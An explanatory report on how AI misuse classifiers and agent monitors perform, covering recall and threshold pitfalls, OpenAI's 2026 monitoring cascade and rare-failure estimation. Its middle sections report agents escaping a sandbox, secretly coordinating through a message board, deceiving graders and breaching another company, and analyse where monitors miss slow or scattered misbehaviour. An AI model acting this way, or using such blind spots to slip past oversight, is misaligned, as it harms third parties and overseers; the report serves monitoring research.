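Most tests measure recall on all harmful requests, including those the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately for requests the model refused and requests it answered. He had an AI model rewrite 647 harmful requests from public test sets in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered only 12 of the blunt versions but 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries.

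He then tested seven monitors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four of the monitors were language models that read the prompt. The other three used Gemma's activations, including Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. These are the results for the indirect versions:

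| Monitor | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Simple linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did better on the requests that Gemma refused than on those it answered, though for gpt-oss-safeguard the gap is small enough to be chance. The paper's title therefore describes some monitors much better than others. Ordinary recall can be misleading. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions, but Gemma would have answered only 12 of those. Qwen3Guard missed about 250 of the 340 indirect versions that Gemma answered.

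Karne found the gap in every category of harm when he pooled the four language models. Requests within a category can still differ in severity, so Gemma may have answered the milder ones, which monitors could reasonably let through. But two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the blunt version and answered in a softer one.

He proposes that both Gemma and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. To test this, he shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. He says this is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it, because he tested only one monitor.

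Retraining helped more than adding monitors. Training Qwen3Guard on all three versions of other harmful requests raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 24% to 98%, but it then also flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three versions to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%.

By contrast, the best pair of monitors, in which either could raise the alarm, missed 163 of the 344 requests at a joint false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. The pair would still have missed 149 if the two monitors' misses had been unrelated, so shared misses explain only a small part of its poor result. The pair did poorly mostly because both thresholds had to be raised to keep the joint false-alarm rate within 1%.

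### The model's own refusal as a detector

A model that refuses a request has in effect classified it as harmful, with no extra computation. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used these refusals as a baseline for 38 ways of reading activations in 15 open models. Their test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that many harmful ones looked innocent and many harmless ones looked alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

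| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the user's request | 31% |
| Classifier based only on word frequencies | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate language model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Activations at the end of the request contain information about the prompt that is largely independent of whether the model will refuse, but monitors that use them do no better than the refusal itself. Latent Guard catches more when it uses activations from just before the reply. The typical gain within a single model was 7 percentage points, less than the difference between the two medians in the table suggests.

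Mishra and colleagues then looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Just before the reply, the score strongly followed each model's own choice, which it wouldn't do if it depended only on the prompt. It followed that choice almost as strongly as the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal did. A monitor like this will tend to fail on the same prompts where the model's refusal fails. In the typical model, the monitor caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that the model answered.

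Even the 18% may overstate what the monitor added. The computer counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained certain phrases. In a check of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals worded differently. Some of the monitor's apparent gain therefore comes from refusals that the phrase list missed.

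### What AUROC hides

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the area under its ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It also equals the monitor's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A large service can use only rates well below 1%, which make up less than a hundredth of that average. A monitor that caught no harmful requests at false-alarm rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would be useless to that service but have an AUROC of 0.99.

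Karne's results show how much this matters. The AUROC figures cover all the indirect requests, and the other columns count how many of the 344 requests each monitor missed at three false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | AUROC | Missed at 10% | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 39 | 177 | 298 |
| Probe with learned token weights | 0.92 | 93 | 259 | 337 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.91 | 107 | 270 | 338 |
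| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 108 (at 7.2%) | 162 | 323 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 85 | 245 | 344 |

Both probes have a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, but they miss about 100 more requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 0.1%, every monitor in the table misses most of the requests, and Qwen3Guard misses all of them. Lowering the threshold catches many more requests, but WildGuard gets down to 39 misses only at a threshold that interrupts one harmless user in ten.

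AUROC also depends on how closely the test prompts resemble the training data. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, every activation monitor scored at least 0.998 on prompts from the same sources as its training examples. On the reworded prompts, the original Latent Guard's typical score was 0.62.

### A threshold for one population may not suit another

A score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate. Engineers measure the rate by running the classifier on harmless prompts, so it applies only to traffic like those prompts. Karne took the thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts and applied them to harmless prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, where they flagged 2.0 to 3.6%.

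Raising the thresholds until the monitors flagged only 1% of the second collection restored the false-alarm rate but increased the misses. Of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard's misses rose from 162 to 270, WildGuard's from 177 to 258, and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. Numerical noise can't be the main cause, because misses rose for all three monitors. It does affect gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores bunch so close to the maximum that noise decides some verdicts, and 17 to 25% of requests get a different verdict when the test is repeated. The 153 misses given earlier for the best single monitor also came from gpt-oss-safeguard, but by majority vote over three runs.

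A threshold can also turn out to be too high. Anthropic set the thresholds of its first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the designs refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. Lower thresholds could have caught more misuse while still refusing no more than 0.1% of that traffic.

Differences within the harmless traffic can be far larger. Mishra and colleagues set one linear probe's threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, and the probe then did much better than the model's own refusals. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of attempts to evade safeguards, while the models themselves refused about 4% of them.

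Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on only the ten highest-scoring ones, and by the Poisson rule the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18%. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, or about 200,000 harmless prompts. If engineers drew 200,000 prompts from the service with 100 harmful conversations in a million, about 20 would be real attacks, probably with some of the highest scores. The engineers would have to find and remove these before setting the threshold, or it would end up too high.

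## Monitoring AI agents at OpenAI in 2026

Google's and Anthropic's classifiers look for people who misuse a model, but developers also have to watch for models that misbehave without being asked to. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that can't finish its task by permitted means may try others. OpenAI uses many agents in its own programming and research. It greatly expanded its monitoring in 2026, after some of these agents broke into another company and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

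### Coding sessions, reviewed after they ended

In March OpenAI described how it monitored the agents its employees used to write code. After a session ended, another language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read all of it, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). People then reviewed the more serious cases. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

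OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session set off an alert at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. If there were 30 million sessions, about one in 30,000 set off a moderate alert.

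The 0.1% of traffic that monitoring did not cover came mostly from custom or local setups. If sessions were split like traffic, up to 10,000 of every 10 million could have been uncovered, far more than the number of moderate alerts. These sessions were also not a random sample, since an unusual setup may lead to unusual behaviour.

OpenAI also compared the alerts with incidents that employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of them, and others that might have gone unreported. The employees served as a second detector, much as physicists check one collider trigger against another. But employees can report only what they notice, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and a model that reads the whole session will probably detect those too.

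Suppose there were 100 conspicuous incidents and 100 quiet ones, and the monitor caught all the conspicuous ones but only 10 of the quiet ones. If employees reported 20 of the conspicuous incidents, the comparison would give a recall of 20 out of 20, but the true recall would be 55%. The 90 quiet incidents the monitor missed would not appear in either list. Even for conspicuous incidents, a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall as low as 86%.

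The deliberate tests could have provided a better estimate, because staff knew what they had planted. Making that estimate requires the number of tests that set off no alert, which a count of alerts leaves out.

### The July breach

The agents that caused the trouble in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, not on research workloads such as this one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the company's monitoring, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the test.

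The agents ran in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents looked elsewhere for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have those answers.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet, first at 00:06 UTC |
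| 9 | At night, another agent gets past the sandbox's network controls |
| 11 | The breach of Hugging Face begins, with the first confirmed disclosure of internal data at 04:38 UTC |
| 13 | The breach ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 | A cybersecurity tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
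| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI makes this public |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the breach, and twelve from the first contact with the internet, to trace the attack to its own agents.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion but couldn't identify the model behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible. Combining records from both companies provided the answer. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

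OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to get the alert of 19 July, which was about agents attacking its own research systems, not about the separate attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert and might have taken considerably longer to discover what they had done.

The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters account based on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

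### Alerts that did not stop the test

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another on a shared internal server. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

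The agents used the shared server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The failure set off another alert, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says that its leaders for incident detection and response did not know about the message board, or did not understand what communication between agents meant.

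Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The June and July alerts are examples of the failure to act. The activity had already crossed an alert threshold, so a lower threshold would only have sent the same people more alerts of a type they had decided was tolerable. The person who receives the alerts is also a stage of the cascade, so a miss there does as much harm as a miss by a detector.

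OpenAI has since changed what happens when that person is unsure. Its August plan sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June a run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule should catch more real incidents, but each false alarm may now interrupt an expensive experiment, so the monitors' false-alarm rate matters more than it did.

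### What no single transcript contained

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. METR found that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, nearly 60 per agent, and that 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. A reviewer with one agent's transcript could have seen that it read and wrote notes on a server, but not that more than a thousand others were doing the same.

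The agents also divided the work, though nobody had assigned them to work together. One found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed, and posted them for the others. In another run, an agent only listed and read four files of results that other agents had already taken from Hugging Face's machines and uploaded to a public page. Viewed alone, that run looks much less serious than the attack it was part of.

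Another pattern appears only when someone compares the tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Someone who knew this in advance could have watched the unsolved tasks more closely or removed them.

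OpenAI also re-examined one of the training runs behind the main model. Agents communicated without permission at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, but the more significant cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more frequent. Anyone tracking only the number of unauthorised messages would have missed this increase.

### The system described in October

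On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which describes a system of four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The system is a cascade like those that screen chatbot conversations.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI set them for high recall and accepts that they will flag many harmless items. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer.

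Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools. It works from the same context the agent had when it acted. If the model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent in layer 2 can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. OpenAI has one investigator for security, which looks for cases that require intervention, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying. On sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

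Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. So does traffic from the reinforcement learning of the most advanced models, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes". This could mean that the probes flag so much of this traffic that they would save little work, or that OpenAI doesn't trust them to register weak signs of trouble where a miss would be especially serious. Either way, nothing in this traffic can be lost at layer 0, and the reviewer has to read all of it.

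For these two workloads, the reviewer runs at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. A summary can leave out a step that would have looked suspicious, so it makes sense to check before the details are lost. But a single turn can last a long time, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI now monitors its more capable models more extensively. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the company says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. For somewhat less capable models, it monitors most workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that monitoring covers most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. A test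 like July's ExploitGym run would therefore be monitored today if the model were capable enough.

### What the 5% sample can find

If the probes miss m similar events, and each still has an independent 5% chance of going to the reviewer, the chance that the reviewer gets at least one is 1 − 0.95^m. The same sampling formula applies to discarded collisions.

| Similar events missed | Chance that the reviewer receives at least one |
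|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

It takes 59 misses to reach a 95% chance that the reviewer recognises at least one, if it recognises every one it receives. If it recognises only half of those it receives, it takes 119. On average, a kind of misbehaviour that the probes can't detect would have occurred 20 times by the time the reviewer received its first example.

The sample adds almost nothing to the system's recall. If the probes forward 80% of real incidents, the sample raises that to 81%. It is mainly useful for finding blind spots in the probes so that OpenAI can retrain them, which works well for behaviour that recurs.

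The sample would almost certainly include transcripts from an attack as large as July's. If 700 agents were involved and each had one independent chance of being sampled, the reviewer would receive about 35 of their transcripts even if the probes flagged none. But it would receive them one at a time. If an attack was visible only when two particular transcripts were combined, the system would need to sample both, which has a probability of one in 400, and then connect them.

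### Testing the monitors on July's records

OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has teams try to defeat the system. For the result it has publicised most, it ran the current monitors on the recorded behaviour from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had already claimed in August that its monitors would have given more than a day's warning.

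Those two figures don't fit the earliest escape in OpenAI's timeline. Agents first reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, over 76 hours before the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's data. An alert half an hour later would have given about three days' warning. The 30 hours fit the escape on the night of 9 July much better, but by then agents had already had some access to the internet for about two days. OpenAI may not count the earlier access as an escape, or may have left it out of the replay. The monitors may also have failed to alert on it.

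Even one day's warning would have been valuable. Once the attack on Hugging Face had begun, an alert after 30 minutes would have been too late to prevent the first loss of data, which came only three minutes after the upload of the file that caused it. The alert could still have limited the damage, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single machine to broad control of several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

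The replay is good evidence that the monitors respond to this behaviour and that the July transcripts contained enough to justify an alert. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This could affect a simulated attack but not a replay, because the agents' behaviour is already on record.

The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew what had happened in July while it was improving the monitors, so the replay doesn't show how well they would catch something OpenAI hadn't anticipated. July was also a relatively easy case for a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because the models were very explicit there when they tried to deceive the automated graders. A model that left such plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch. Recorded agents also can't adapt to a monitor, as live ones might.

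The replay also does not provide a false-alarm rate. To measure one, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors at the same thresholds on a large amount of harmless traffic, which would serve the same purpose as the satellite passes on which nobody released any methane. Nor can the replay show how staff would have responded to an earlier alert. In June, people received an alert and let the test continue, so an earlier one might not have prevented the breach.

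In July 2026, the day before it disclosed its role in the breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before its deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. These tests will help with the same failures in later models, but OpenAI could build them only after someone had noticed the failures.

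A live incident in September is more informative in one respect, because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, so this time the human stage worked too. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

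But it is one event, and a monitor that caught only half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. People also know about it largely because the monitors found it. If they missed another escape that month, it might not have come to light yet.

The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that, since late September, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to websites of the US and Australian governments, among others, and has informed over 100 organisations of potential unauthorised activity. Not all of those cases will turn out to be real intrusions. Reviewing stored records is one of the few ways to count misses after the fact. If an old monitor had flagged 20 of 100 confirmed incidents in the stored records, its recall on them was 20%. Its recall on all incidents was probably lower, because the review will have missed some as well.

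Live tests can make up for some of the replay's weaknesses. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These attempts are planted signals that can adapt to the defences. If OpenAI records how many attempts the monitors catch, it can measure their recall for attacks its own models can devise, but not for kinds of misbehaviour the models haven't been asked to attempt.

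Diario TI notes that the replay is OpenAI's own and that nobody has published an independent validation. One may follow, because on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to spend four months testing, among other things, whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

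### Slow and scattered behaviour

Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring systems are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm. A monitor that applies a threshold to each step separately can miss such an attempt even though the steps together are clear evidence of it.

Suppose a monitor gives each step of a session a score that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A slow attempt raises the average score by 0.5 over 50 steps. One rule raises an alarm when any step scores above 3. Another raises an alarm when the sum of all 50 scores exceeds one threshold, which is set to give the same number of false alarms as the first rule.

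| Rule | Harmless sessions flagged | Slow attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any single step above 3 | 6.5% | 27% |
| Total of all 50 steps | 6.5% | 98% |

The scores are the same in both cases, and only where the monitor applies the threshold differs. The example favors the total because it assumes that the scores in a harmless session vary independently and average out. An honest agent that spends hours on a stubborn software fault may get slightly raised scores at every step, and adding them up will make its work look like misbehavior.

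In Arora's example, an agent was assigned to summarise public data on medical spending. When the website of Australia's public health insurance scheme refused it access, the agent tried another way in. Arora argues that a system should treat a refusal followed by a second attempt as a warning sign. That seems right for a website's access controls, but agents that write code constantly meet errors and try something else, and OpenAI wants them to. The company says that agents often should find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. A useful rule would have to distinguish deliberate barriers from faults.

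A monitor can also add up evidence from many agents, but someone has to decide what to add. In July the agents shared a server, which failed under heavy traffic. A count of messages on that server would have stood out weeks earlier. But if only one agent in 1,200 misbehaves, it will be hard to detect in the combined score. With the same scores as before, a slow attempt adds 25 points to an agent's total. That stands out against the random variation in the agent's own total over 50 steps, which is about 7, but not against the variation in the combined total for 1,200 such agents, which is about 245. A monitor therefore needs totals for each agent as well as for each group.

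OpenAI's later layers can combine evidence in this way. The investigating agent can read an agent's whole history, and layer 3 includes network records. But both start only after the reviewer in layer 1 has flagged something, so they can't help if every transcript looks acceptable by itself. OpenAI is also adding detectors that don't depend on the reviewer: tools that watch the volume of network traffic, tripwires that no legitimate program should touch, and automated checks of whether its controls still work. The alert that finally exposed the July incident came from a cybersecurity tool of this general kind.

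### The cost of reading everything

Reviewing a session after every turn takes more computation than reviewing it once at the end. If a session has 20 turns of equal length and the reviewer reads everything so far after each one, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text instead of 20. Engineers can reduce this by storing some of the earlier computation or by giving the reviewer only the recent part of the conversation, but a reviewer that sees only the recent part can miss an attempt spread over many turns.

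The random sample also adds to the cost of review. If the probes flagged 5.5% of traffic, the share that Anthropic's probe passes on, the sample would add 5% of the remaining 94.5%. The reviewer would then read about 10.2% of traffic instead of 5.5%, which would nearly double the cost of layer 1. That would still be about a tenth of the cost of having the reviewer read everything, as it does for internal Codex use and the most advanced training runs.

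The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day.

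## Model failures too rare to appear in testing

OpenAI's monitors look for failures in models that are already running. Before release, developers have to rely on tests, which usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts, and testers try n prompts independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

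(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures in a billion uses. The true rate could be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

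The rule also holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real ones. Suppose 1% of real prompts come at the end of very long conversations, which the test leaves out, and the model fails on 20% of those. It then fails on 0.2% of all real prompts, twice the supposed limit, and running more tests without long conversations would not reveal it. Near-duplicate prompts cause a milder problem. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions 30 times each, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, for which the limit is 3%.

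Testers can also miss a failure because they look at only one reply. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models. For each question, they first generated a single reply by taking the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 replies.

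| Model | Questions with a harmful single reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Even when a model passes every test, some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this to forecast failures that the test itself is too small to show. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the bad output, and convert it into a score:

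ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ then falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring test prompts. Among n prompts in real use, the worst should score about as high as the top 1/n of all prompts. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

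ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that, on the fitted line, the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5, and the line continues as follows.

| Number of prompts | Forecast chance of failure on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
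| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Small errors in the test grow when its results are extrapolated to more prompts. If the worst of 1,000 prompts had a one in 32,000 chance of causing a failure instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would change from one in 60 to one in 340.

Jones and colleagues tried this on AI-written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence. Their method, which fits a curve to only the ten worst prompts in the sample, was off by an average factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all of them. With 1,000 test prompts, their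 average error was a factor of about 20. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when each of n prompts gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause one. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to predict whether there will be one failure or twenty.

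In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Deployments in the main tests were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, which is true if the line stays straight. When they estimated probabilities from repeated replies, many but not all of the tails looked straight.

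The line would not predict a new type of failure. Suppose one real prompt in a million contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model give a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, and without it the ten worst prompts would provide no evidence of the failure. The forecast in the example would still be one in 15 for the worst of a million prompts, but the phrase would cause about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help if the tail bends gradually but not if nobody has used the phrase yet.

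### Making rare failures common

Another approach, importance sampling, is to test on prompts that make failures more likely and then correct for that choice of prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024) adapted this statistical method to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If prompt x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

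Suppose a failure occurs on one real prompt in a million, and testers use a mix in which the prompts that cause it are 10,000 times as common. About 100 of 10,000 tests will fail. Each failure counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate is

100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000

Ordinary sampling would need 100 million tests to find 100 failures. To reduce that number by altering the mix of prompts, testers must already know how to make the failure common. If half the failures come from another kind of prompt that the altered mix doesn't favour, 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss those failures, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the testers find no failures, they will estimate a rate of zero.

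Wu and Hilton's second method, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding a failure. They record a model's activations on ordinary prompts, split each set into two parts, and combine every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and they count how many would produce the rare output. The method treats the two parts as independent. If large values of the two parts rarely occur together, the recombination will create cases that never happen in practice, and the estimate will be too high.

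They tested both methods on transformers with one, two or four layers, where the rare event was a particular next token with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They determined the true probabilities from 4.3 billion runs per model and type of prompt, and gave each method 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But many estimates were zero, which their scoring rule could not handle. They therefore adjusted the estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer who needed an estimate would not have.

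Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because in some cases no search can succeed. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. They report that importance sampling often fails to find the rarest events and that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate them. Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, one could keep the tenth of activations that come closest to producing the output, generate variations of these, and repeat.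 Six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The variations come from a fitted model of the activations, so errors in that model carry over into the estimate.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because its estimates were too high. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might well prefer overestimates.

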